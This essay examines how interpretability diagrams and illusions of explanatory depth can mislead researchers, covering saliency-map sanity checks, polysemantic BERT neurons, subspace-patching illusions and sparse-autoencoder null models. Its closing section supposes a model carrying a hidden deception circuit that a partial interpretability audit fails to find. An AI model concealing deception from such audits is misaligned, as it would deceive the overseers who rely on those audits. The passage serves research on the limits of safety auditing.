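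An explanation can also be tested by changing the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that is active on the first character of text emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They rewrote what the piece adds so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", for a surprised face, and the model then used that ending much more often. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. They also chose emoticons because only a few pieces seemed to be involved in processing them. Still, they had predicted the effect of changing one of about 10,000 pieces, and a wrong account of that piece would probably have led to a different result.

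## Do diagrams make people think they understand more than they do?

Even when a circuit has passed every test, people can read more into its diagram than it shows. Psychologists have studied how well people notice the limits of an explanation, mostly with household devices, illustrated science lessons and charts about AI systems. People often fail to notice what an explanation leaves out, although good diagrams also help them learn.

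### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people judge their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, reports that people's ratings fell sharply along the way, and that many were shocked by their ignorance.

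Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to believe one understands how something works until asked to explain it in detail. People overestimated their knowledge much less for facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't explain the result.

People overestimated their understanding of a device more when a larger share of its parts was visible. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake what they can see in an object for something they know. A circuit diagram might encourage the same mistake, because all its parts are visible and most have familiar names.

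They also suggested that people confuse levels of explanation. Someone who learns that brakes slow a car may feel that they understand the brake lines and pads too. In the drawing of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about Dallas, the box "say a capital" describes what a group of features does, and readers can easily mistake knowing this for knowing how the features do it. Ordinary language adds to the confusion because, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, "How does this work?" can be a request for operating instructions or for a mechanism.

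A drop in people's ratings of their own understanding is only indirect evidence of a gap in their knowledge. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining one thing also exposes people's illusion of understanding unrelated things. Some of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence, so testing what people know is more informative.

### Drawing a bicycle

The psychologist Rebecca Lawson ran such a test in 2006. She gave participants a sketch of a bicycle without its pedals, chain and part of its frame, and asked them to draw the missing parts. They then tried to choose the correct picture of each part from four options. Lawson counted mistakes that would seriously impair a bicycle, such as a chain around both wheels, which would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

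| Participants | Made a mistake when drawing | Made a mistake when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 44% | 40% |
| 94 non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 60% | 55% |
| 68 cycling experts | 9% | 13% |
| 58 non-experts with a real bicycle in front of them | 16% | 12% |

Telling people to think about how a bicycle works didn't help. Lawson attributes the second group's higher error rate largely to a different mix of men and women. Choosing from finished pictures was barely easier than drawing, so poor drawing skills weren't the main problem. Many people who had learned to ride a bicycle evidently thought a picture of one that couldn't work looked right.

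The task also did little to correct people's confidence. The first group's average self-rating went from 4.6 to 4.5 out of 7, and the second group's from 4.2 to 4.0, changes small enough to be due to chance. Drawing a mechanism may do less to correct confidence than explaining it in words, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

The non-experts who could look at a real bicycle did about as well as the experts. Someone with a circuit diagram open can similarly read many answers off the page. This makes diagrams useful, but it can also lead people to misjudge what they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that part of the illusion may come from believing one "knows" whatever one can easily get from an outside source, such as a search engine.

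### Pictures next to text

In 2010, Michael Serra and John Dunlosky studied pictures rather than objects such as zips and bicycles. Students read a text about how lightning forms, either without pictures, with diagrams, or with photographs of lightning. Both kinds of picture made students expect to do better on a test, but only the diagrams improved their scores. The students seem to have relied on a general belief that pictures help, without checking whether these ones had helped them.

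In 2014, Allison Jaeger and Jennifer Wiley studied whether pictures affect how well students can tell which texts they have understood best. In two experiments, students read several science texts with no pictures, with decorative pictures or with pictures that explained the content. They judged how well they had understood each text, then took tests that required them to draw inferences. Jaeger and Wiley calculated the correlation between each student's judgements and scores. A student who felt surest about the texts they later scored best on would have a high correlation, even if they were overconfident about all of them. Decorative pictures could weaken this correlation.

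Both studies are stronger evidence against photographs of lightning than against diagrams of how lightning works. A circuit diagram is meant to explain, so it is more like the pictures that did less harm. But if simply seeing a picture makes readers more confident, a wrong diagram may raise their confidence as much as a right one.

Animations seem to carry a similar risk, at least for some learners. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, cite a 2013 study in which animations created an illusion of understanding, especially among people with low general learning scores. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which learners received the same kind of physics explanation as either a text or a video. The two groups didn't differ in how much they learned or believed they had understood, so pictures don't always inflate confidence.

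### The brain-image effect that did not replicate

The best-known claim about persuasive scientific pictures has not held up well. In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel had students read short articles about brain research, some of which drew bad conclusions. One argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because both use the same part of the brain. Students rated the scientific reasoning higher when an article included a picture of brain activity than when it had a bar chart or no picture.

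Robert Michael and colleagues tried and failed to build on this finding. In 2013 they published ten replications of one of the original experiments, with nearly 2,000 participants. They combined their results with the original data and concluded that a brain image has little or no effect on whether people believe an article.

These experiments measured belief rather than understanding, but they give us reason not to assume that any technical-looking picture will impress people. The results of Serra and Dunlosky, and of Jaeger and Wiley, don't depend on the brain-image effect, but they come from far fewer participants than the replications and are weaker evidence than the many experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth.

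### Diagrams also teach

There is a lot of evidence that people learn more when a text has good diagrams. The psychologist Richard Mayer has spent decades comparing lessons with and without pictures, on how things such as bicycle pumps, car brakes and lightning work. In *Multimedia Learning* (2009), Mayer reports that in all 11 comparisons, people given words and pictures were better at applying what they had learned than people given words alone. The median advantage was 1.39 standard deviations, which is very large for an educational experiment. However, the lessons were short, and the pictures showed mechanisms that experts already understood, whereas researchers drawing a circuit in a language model are often still trying to find out what the mechanism is.

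A diagram may work best when the reader has to do some of the explaining. In 2003 Shaaron Ainsworth and Andrea Th Loizou taught 20 students about the human circulatory system, ten from a text and ten from diagrams, and prompted all of them to explain the material to themselves. The students with diagrams did better on the tests and produced more explanations. The study was small, and since everyone got the prompts, it can't show how the diagrams would have worked without them. In one of Jaeger and Wiley's experiments, such prompts didn't generally help students judge their own understanding better, though they had some benefits when the pictures were explanatory.

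Having to use an explanation seems to correct the illusion better. In a study of 244 physics students, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer compared students who only watched a video with students who also applied its content to new situations. Immediately afterwards, the illusion of understanding was 0.69 standard deviations smaller in those who did the extra task. In a second study, with 175 participants, tasks that only required remembering the video worked about as well in the long run as the harder tasks. People who knew little about the subject beforehand were more prone to the illusion.

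These findings are compatible because a diagram can increase someone's understanding and increase their confidence even more. Whether it does probably depends on whether the reader has to use the diagram for something they could get wrong, such as predicting the result of an ablation.

### Explanations of AI systems

Experiments on explanations of AI mostly use charts. A popular method, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among its inputs. For a loan decision, it might show that an applicant's income raised their score by 8 points and their debts lowered it by 5. Like an attribution graph, a SHAP explanation describes a single case.

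In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people using SHAP. They showed explanations in a spreadsheet-like display to 40 people without technical training in supervised sessions, and to 107 people online. Participants had to work out how the model behaved in general from explanations of individual predictions. They became less confident in their understanding once the researchers tested them, much as in the experiment with zips and can openers.

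Even people with technical training have trouble with such charts. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues interviewed 11 data scientists in 2020 and surveyed another 197 about two widely used interpretability tools, one of them SHAP. Many trusted the tools too much or used them wrongly, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied what people do when an explanation doesn't contain the answer they want. They trained a small neural network to score applications for a higher credit card limit from six facts about each applicant. Nine people without training in machine learning examined three kinds of chart about one applicant. The first showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the score. The second showed the smallest changes that would produce a better score. The third had a curve for each fact, showing how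 the score would change if only that fact changed.

The participants usually read the charts correctly, but they rarely recognised when a chart didn't contain the answer to a question. All nine tried to use the curves to decide which facts had mattered most to the score. One reasoned that the payment record had the steepest curve, "so it affected the current result the most".

A simple scoring rule shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose an applicant's score goes up by 10 points for each unit their payment record is above average, and by 2 points for each unit their income is. An applicant with an average payment record and an income 5 units above average gets 10 extra points, all of them from income, even though the curve for the payment record is five times as steep.

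Showing all three charts together did not reliably correct the mistakes, even though the right answers were now available. Some participants picked a favourite chart and took the others as confirming their interpretation of it. Others ignored a chart that didn't fit their interpretation. All nine participants also assumed that one applicant's curves would apply to other applicants.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online, showing each person a chart of either the contributions or the curves. Six of the ten questions couldn't be answered from the chart, and every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation". Some participants had first practised with a chatbot that explained what their chart couldn't show. Others had practised with a version that also produced a chart containing the answer to their question. Nobody could use the chatbot during the test.

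| Preparation | Unanswerable questions recognised, contributions chart | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves chart |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and a short description | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied a suitable chart | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With the contributions chart, accuracy on the questions that the chart could answer rose from 67.6% to about 80% among the people who had used a chatbot. This suggests that they hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often, since that should have lowered their accuracy on those questions. They also spent more time on the study, which may account for some of the improvement.

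Participants rated the charts about equally easy to understand whichever preparation they had, so how easy a chart felt was a poor guide to whether people knew its limits. The group that had only heard about the limits judged the contributions chart to be less detailed than the group without a chatbot did, although both saw the same chart. Learning what an explanation leaves out can make it less satisfying but more useful.

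### From charts to circuit diagrams

Readers of an attribution graph could easily make the same mistakes as the people with the credit charts. They may assume that a graph of one prompt explains how the model handles all similar prompts. They may also make up a reason why the model attended to a particular word, though the graph often can't show the reason.

None of the experiments described here tested circuit diagrams on the researchers who use them. Rozenblit and Keil used the names of devices and written explanations. Lawson, Serra and Dunlosky, Jaeger and Wiley, and Ainsworth and Loizou used diagrams or other pictures, but of things outside AI. The studies of AI explanations used charts, and only Kaur and colleagues studied professionals. Interpretability researchers know much more about their diagrams than a loan applicant knows about a chart, and Lawson's experts made far fewer mistakes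 about bicycles than other people did. But bicycles are well understood, and nobody yet has that kind of expertise on the inside of a language model.

The method of Xuan and colleagues would be easy to adapt. Researchers could look at the Dallas graph and say whether the model would take the same route for Oakland, what would happen if someone suppressed the "Texas" features, and how the model chose which words to attend to. Experiments on the model could check some of these answers, while for other questions the right answer is "cannot tell". A second group could read the same information as text, which would separate the effect of the drawing from that of the explanation.

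### Is the feeling of understanding any use?

Philosophers of science have argued about whether the feeling that something makes sense deserves attention. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argued that the feeling strongly influences which explanations people accept but is a poor guide to which are true. Galen wrongly blamed melancholy on black bile, and Ptolemy was sure, also wrongly, that the lengths of the days would make no sense unless the earth were at the centre of the universe. Darwin found natural selection a satisfying explanation too, and he was right. Because the feeling accompanies both true and false explanations, Trout concluded that it is trustworthy only when the explanation is accurate.

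Trout traced the feeling to two well-known biases, overconfidence and hindsight. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that one would have expected it. It is a particular risk with attribution graphs because the reader already knows the model's answer. Once someone knows that the answer is "Austin", a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" looks almost inevitable. Making a prediction before the experiment avoids this problem. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that scientists preregister their studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, as a way to discover that they understand less than they thought.

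The philosopher Henk de Regt replied to Trout in 2004 that understanding is more than a feeling and that science needs it. He argued that scientists must be able to use a theory before they can explain anything with it, and that this takes skill and judgement. De Regt and Dennis Dieks later proposed that scientists understand a theory if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who pictures a gas as molecules bouncing around in a box can see that heating it will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder.

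By this standard, a circuit diagram provides understanding if it lets someone see roughly what the model will do when something changes. A person who has studied the Dallas drawing should be able to predict, without running the model, that suppressing "say a capital" will make it give answers that aren't capitals. Trout could accept that as a sign of understanding too. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places Trout and de Regt at opposite ends of a spectrum, but describes both as identifying understanding with abilities such as answering questions and making predictions.

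Stephen Grimm took a position between the two in 2009, arguing that the feeling can be reliable when a person's background beliefs are accurate. A mechanic's sense that a diagnosis fits is more reliable than a passenger's because the mechanic's beliefs about engines are mostly true. Grimm doesn't think the feeling is infallible. Nguyen notes in *The seductions of clarity* that Grimm has defended Trout against the view that people always know when they understand. Grimm's condition is hard to meet in interpretability. If researchers still disagree about whether neurons or learned features are the right parts, they can't yet be sure their background beliefs are accurate enough to make the feeling reliable.

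### Understanding the diagram and understanding the network

Ylikoski accepts that the feeling of understanding often misleads but thinks Trout's evidence was weak. Trout relied on studies of general overconfidence, whose methods critics have challenged, and cited none about explanations. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments are better evidence because they found an effect specific to explanations. Ylikoski also thinks the feeling is useful, because nobody can investigate everything fully and people need some signal that they know enough to proceed, even if it is sometimes wrong.

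Ylikoski argues that scientists are probably prone to the illusion too. They have the same minds as everyone else, and unlike participants in an experiment, they can't look up the correct explanation. Journals have detailed rules for reporting data and methods but hardly any for explanations, which often appear only vaguely in the discussion. Ylikoski presents these claims as hypotheses, having found little research on scientists that could test them. Keil's *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) similarly notes that ordinary people's explanations are coarse and full of gaps, and that scientists may not be so different.

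One of Ylikoski's seven sources of illusion applies directly to network diagrams. Scientists often understand a phenomenon through a complicated representation. Learning to use it is a real achievement, and they may confuse understanding the representation with understanding the phenomenon. A newcomer to attribution graphs has to learn what a transcoder feature is, what an arrow measures and how researchers merge features into boxes. After that work, following a graph from "Dallas" to "Austin" can feel like understanding the model.

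Understanding a graph and understanding the model it represents need different tests. People show that they understand the graph by drawing the right conclusions from it, and that they understand the model by predicting what it will do, changing it successfully and answering questions about what would have happened in other circumstances. Someone could do perfectly on the first kind of test even if the graph misrepresented the model.

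Ylikoski's main remedy is to make explanations more explicit, for example by stating the contrast to be explained. "Why did the model answer 'Austin'?" is vague. The "Texas" features are the relevant part of the diagram if the question is why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", but the "say a capital" features matter more if the alternative is another Texan city. Stating the contrast also makes it easier to notice which contrasts a diagram can't explain, such as why the model attended to one word rather than another.

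### When clarity ends an inquiry

Nguyen suggests that people treat confusion as a sign to keep thinking and a sense of clarity as a sign that they have thought enough, so an explanation that feels clear may stop them from looking for its flaws. Nguyen presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing, and supports it with research on how easily people process information. For example, people are more likely to believe a statement in a more legible typeface.

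Anyone who wants to win people over can exploit this by building what Nguyen calls a "cartoon of understanding". It sorts everything into simple categories and has a quick explanation for whatever comes up, as many conspiracy theories do. The cartoon can be more appealing than a real explanation because its maker doesn't have to get anything right. It also only has to seem right until people stop examining it.

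The comparison with conspiracy theories is limited because interpretability researchers are trying to get things right. But Nguyen argues that systems can have the same effect unintentionally. A single number that ranks countries by quality of life is useful for administration, but it can make people overestimate how well they know how the countries compare. A tidy diagram of a network is useful for similar reasons and could mislead in a similar way. *The Flatland Fallacy* describes the same danger in psychology, where explanations with only a few dimensions can make researchers wrongly think they understand something much more complex.

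Choosing which diagrams to publish may make the problem worse, because a satisfying diagram is more likely to end up in a paper than a confusing one. If people choose diagrams partly for how clear they feel, the published ones will feel clearer than typical ones, whether or not they are more accurate.

Nguyen does not blame people for relying on a feeling of clarity, since they have limited time and must somehow decide when to stop investigating. The habit does the most harm in subjects such as morality, where mistakes have no obvious consequences, and less in bridge-building, where a bad theory leads to bridges that fall down. Artificial networks are closer to bridges, because someone who feels that a diagram has made everything clear can test it. They can write down what should happen when the part of the network represented by one box is switched off, then run the model to check.

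## When have simple pictures misled researchers who study networks?

Between 2018 and 2023, several popular ways of picturing networks failed tests of this kind. Specialists had found each of them convincing, and the problems appeared only when someone compared the picture with one from an untrained network, tried new data or examined an intervention more closely.

### Heat maps from untrained networks

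A saliency map shows which parts of an input, usually a photograph, mattered to a network's decision. The simplest kind uses gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would change the score for an answer. These maps tend to look noisy, so researchers developed methods that produce cleaner ones. One of these, Guided BackProp, works backwards from the answer to the pixels and discards negative influences at every ReLU. On a photograph of a bird, it highlights the bird's outline, which looks like good evidence that the network was using the bird.

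In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the output. The gradient maps changed, as they should, but the Guided BackProp maps stayed almost the same even after all the weights had been replaced. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. On a picture of a handwritten zero, Guided BackProp still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer.

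An edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no network, produces strikingly similar pictures. Some other saliency methods have a related problem because they multiply each pixel's brightness by its gradient, or do something close to that. Suppose five pixels have brightnesses 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, forming a bright stroke on a black background.

| Network | Gradients | Brightness × gradient |
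|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.3, −0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0.8, 0.5, 0 |
| Random weights | −0.6, 0.4, −0.7, 0.3, 0.9 | 0, 0, −0.7, 0.3, 0 |

Both maps show the stroke because a black pixel gets zero whatever the network computes. The values differ in sign between the two maps, but a map that shows only their size hides this difference. The bird's outline also remained visible through several stages of randomisation, although the agreement between the signed values disappeared almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

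*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result of the test depends on the images. Guided BackProp and plain gradients both passed when the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. This makes sense, because in a photograph of a single bird a correct map and an edge map would highlight much the same pixels. So failing the original test doesn't prove that a method is useless. But someone looking at a map of an ordinary photograph still can't tell whether it reflects the network or just the photograph.

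Randomisation has since become a routine check. A technical review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), lists it among the ways to evaluate saliency methods, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to networks that locate objects in a scene. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces a new kind of map and reports how it changes when the weights are random.

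### One neuron, several meanings

To label a neuron in a language model, researchers often read the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021) did this with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most strongly to those about what a song means. Among Wikipedia sentences, it responded most strongly to ones that began with a date. In novels, the top sentences included descriptions of people pulling a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear label that was wrong for the other two.

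To find out how common this was, annotators read sentences in sets of ten and looked for a shared pattern. They didn't know whether a set contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, the sentences that scored highest along a random direction in activation space, or sentences drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% |
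| A random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% |

The neurons look highly meaningful when compared with random sentences, but no more meaningful than random directions. They also averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar ones close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of similar sentences is furthest out in each. The annotators contributed too, since the most generous found almost three times as many patterns per set as the strictest.

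Some directions did have a consistent relationship to words. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked pairs of neurons and common words, and in 1.9% of them the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. But nobody could have identified those directions by reading the ten sentences from a single collection that activated them most.

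Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to use several datasets, and some later studies have done so. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examines neurons that promote a particular next word, using sets of texts that each came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron responded most strongly only in one kind of text.

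### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar data

The experiments in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) come closest to testing whether a simple picture of a network can be faithful. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues simplified part of a transformer, ran the simplified version as a working model, and compared its predictions with the original's on familiar and unfamiliar data.

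Their first transformers had two layers and learned to close brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep. Two-dimensional plots of the vectors that control attention suggested that the first layer works out how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses that depth to find the most recent bracket that still needs closing. People had already written a similar algorithm for the task.

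Friedman and colleagues then reduced those attention vectors in the second layer to their four most important dimensions. On new sequences whose patterns of opening and closing had appeared in training, the simplified version made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it.

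The simplified versions seem to have kept coarse information, such as the parity of a bracket's depth (odd or even), and lost finer distinctions. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model closes each bracket by finding the most recent opening bracket whose depth has the right parity. In `({})`, the last bracket has to match the round one at depth 1. The curly one is at depth 2, so the model correctly picks the round one. In `({[]})`, the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth is the square one at depth 3, so the model wrongly closes with a square bracket. If all the test sequences were like the first, this error would go unnoticed.

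Checking how much variance is preserved wouldn't reveal the problem either. Suppose one coordinate is 10 for odd depths and −10 for even ones, while another grows by 0.1 with each level. Over depths 1 to 10, the first coordinate accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance, but dropping the second removes everything that distinguishes depth 1 from depth 3.

Simplification can also make a network look better than it is. In another simplified version, each position gave all its attention to its best match instead of spreading it out. This version matched the original well except on sequences nested more than ten deep. On those, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better, so someone relying on the simplified version would have overestimated the network's accuracy.

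Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in somewhat larger models trained to predict the next character of Java programs. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only cases that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest for words that had appeared earlier in the program. Simplifying one head, which seems to be an induction head, cut agreement on those words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which are often predictable from the text just before them. More deeply nested Java showed no clear gap.

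These were small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once, as most circuit diagrams do, might cause larger errors. Choosing the important dimensions from a wider range of data might reduce the errors, but it wouldn't help with a feature that matters even though it varies little. Neuroscientists have had the same trouble with the retina. They long studied it with simple bars and grids, and so missed neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

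Researchers now often check a circuit on prompts they didn't use to find it. Geng and colleagues did this when they found that scores can favour the worse of two circuits. If the new prompts are for the same task, this check is easier to pass than the tests Friedman and colleagues used, because their simplified bracket models would have passed it.

### A swap that opened an unused route

Researchers often look for the direction that carries a feature by using swaps like those in tests of causal abstraction, but copying only the part of an activation that lies along a candidate direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can succeed even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

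Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. It has three hidden units:

- The first copies the input but has no effect on the output.
- The second is always 0, but the output would include twice its value if it were ever active.
- The third copies the input and passes it on.

The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on 1 and swaps in values from a run on 5.

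| What the researcher swaps | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| First unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second units | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last swap works as well as swapping the third unit, though neither of the two units it changes normally carries the number to the output. The two runs differ along the halfway direction only because the first unit differs. The swap spreads that difference equally over both units, which switches on the second unit, and this can change the output. A diagram based on this result would show a route that the network never uses without the swap.

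Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a name. Some of its attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. One MLP block after those heads seems to play almost no part in the task, but the researchers used an automatic search and still found a direction in it that appeared to carry this information. Swapping along that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but only 13.5% after they took out the part of the direction that can't affect later steps. Swapping the whole block made the preference slightly stronger. They even found a more powerful direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

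Such a block can contain many misleading directions because it has 3,072 neurons but writes to a running vector of 768 dimensions. At least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space therefore have no effect on anything later. The same trick can make the larger GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". It also helps explain why researchers had earlier been able to edit a fact by changing layers that didn't seem to store it.

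The search worked properly in the running vector, where Makelov and colleagues found a direction that removed 140.7% of the preference, so the model on average came to favour the wrong name. The effect was still 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the name-moving heads can't read, and swapping the whole vector gave 123.6%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, objected to the word "illusion". They noted that swapping along the suspicious direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with about 85% in one of their own studies, and concluded that the search had failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point. They argued that several components often contribute to the same behavior, so a component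 is important if swapping it removes about half of the model's preference, even if the swap rarely changes the answer alone.

Wu and colleagues also argued that the check can reject a good direction. In the small network, they took the third unit's direction, removed the part that can't affect the output, and swapped along what was left. The output was 1.8 instead of 5. But removing that part shortened the direction, which weakened the swap. With the length restored, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a swap requires, the output is 5 for both this direction and the misleading one. Only one direction in the small network affects the output, so it is a poor test of the check. In GPT-2, the check did distinguish the direction in the MLP block from the one in the running vector.

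Part of the dispute is about what to call a direction that works only when a researcher intervenes. Wu and colleagues would treat it as an interesting fact about the network's geometry. But someone drawing a diagram needs to know whether the network uses that direction on ordinary inputs, and a successful swap doesn't show this. Since 2023, researchers have been able to check quickly by swapping the whole component and by repeating the swap without the part of the direction that has no effect.

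### Dead salmon and random transformers

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain whose activity seemed related to social emotions. A scan covers many locations, and some will appear to respond by chance. Someone who tests 10,000 locations, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, should expect about ten false alarms.

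*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on networks has the same problem, because most of its popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. One important alternative is a null model, a version of the network that lacks whatever the researcher hopes to find.

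Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used null models to test sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many cases, especially in the larger models, automatically generated descriptions of the features predicted where the features were active about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

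The features from the random networks were mostly simple. One responded to the word "small", another to "tasks" and a third to "Christian". A random network can produce such features because it still gives every occurrence of a word the same starting vector, and random layers preserve much of that pattern. When Heap and colleagues gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

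Heap and colleagues did separate the trained networks from the random ones with a different measure, which was how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. Features in later layers covered more words in the trained networks but stayed narrow in the random ones, and some of the broad features still had accurate descriptions. Autoencoders may therefore find things that a network has learned, but a high average score for their descriptions isn't evidence that they have.

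In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network but randomised parts of the autoencoder, either the directions of its features or the pattern of when they are active. These partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used the features to edit the model's behaviour, the partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The researchers also made artificial data from features they had chosen themselves. Three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of those features, although the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variance.

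This result is more serious for circuit diagrams than Heap and colleagues' result because it concerns features of trained networks. If a dictionary of partly random features can score almost as well as a learned one, a readable set of boxes is weak evidence that the network computes with the features they represent. However, the results are for autoencoders. Researchers use transcoders for attribution graphs, and those need the same test.

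### A chip with a known diagram

When researchers use artificial data, they know the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) had the same advantage with a real machine. They applied popular neuroscience methods to a simulation of an old microprocessor that engineers understand completely, from its transistors to its overall logic.

In one experiment, researchers removed transistors one at a time from a chip running three video games. Some transistors were essential to only one game. A neuroscientist who got such a result from a brain might draw those parts as a box labeled "Donkey Kong". But the transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that only one of the games needed. The methods found real patterns in the data but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

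Each transistor in the experiment really was necessary for its game, so the mistake would be in the label. Testing the chip on more games would correct many such labels, because a part that helps to add numbers would eventually matter to another game.

### The missing comparisons

Most of these pictures looked convincing because researchers had no suitable baseline. Even with a baseline, the method would have looked excellent if Bolukbasi and colleagues had compared neurons only with random sentences, or if Heap and colleagues had compared trained models only with the version that had no stable word vectors. A useful null model keeps everything that might produce the result by itself, such as the text and the network's design, and removes only what the researcher wants to find.

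The examples were also highly selected. The ten Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most were about 0.006% of the collection, so they are little evidence of how the neuron responds to the rest. Selection can make a network look messier than it is, too. This may have happened with the neuron that seemed to detect both cats and cars until Cammarata noticed a shape they share.

Testing a diagram on too narrow a range of inputs is a harder problem to correct, because nobody can test every input. Friedman and colleagues knew which kinds of bracket sequence to add to their tests because they had designed the task. Nobody has a list of the kinds of text on which a diagram of a large language model might fail.

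### Declaring a model safe

The same mistakes could matter much more if a company used diagrams to decide whether a model is safe. Barez and colleagues think false confidence may be the most insidious risk of interpretability research. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no circuit for deception, when there could be one in the other 70%.

The team has learned little from finding nothing. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the model had such a circuit, that the circuit was equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and that the team would certainly recognise it. Finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 7%. In practice the team might not recognise the circuit, and nobody has a reliable way to measure what share of a model's computations someone has examined.

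In another of their examples, a team checks the 1,000 autoencoder features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds that none of them contributes to deception. A feature with a harmless description could still contribute. The "medication safety deflection" group in Llama had a harmless description, but switching it off eliminated the harmful advice.

A replacement model can also mislead researchers because the original network may compute the same outputs differently. If a team finds no deception circuit in the replacement, the original could still have one. Even careful work on an original network can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers published an explanation in 2023 of how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Another team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one,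 and in 2025 a third team found gaps in both.

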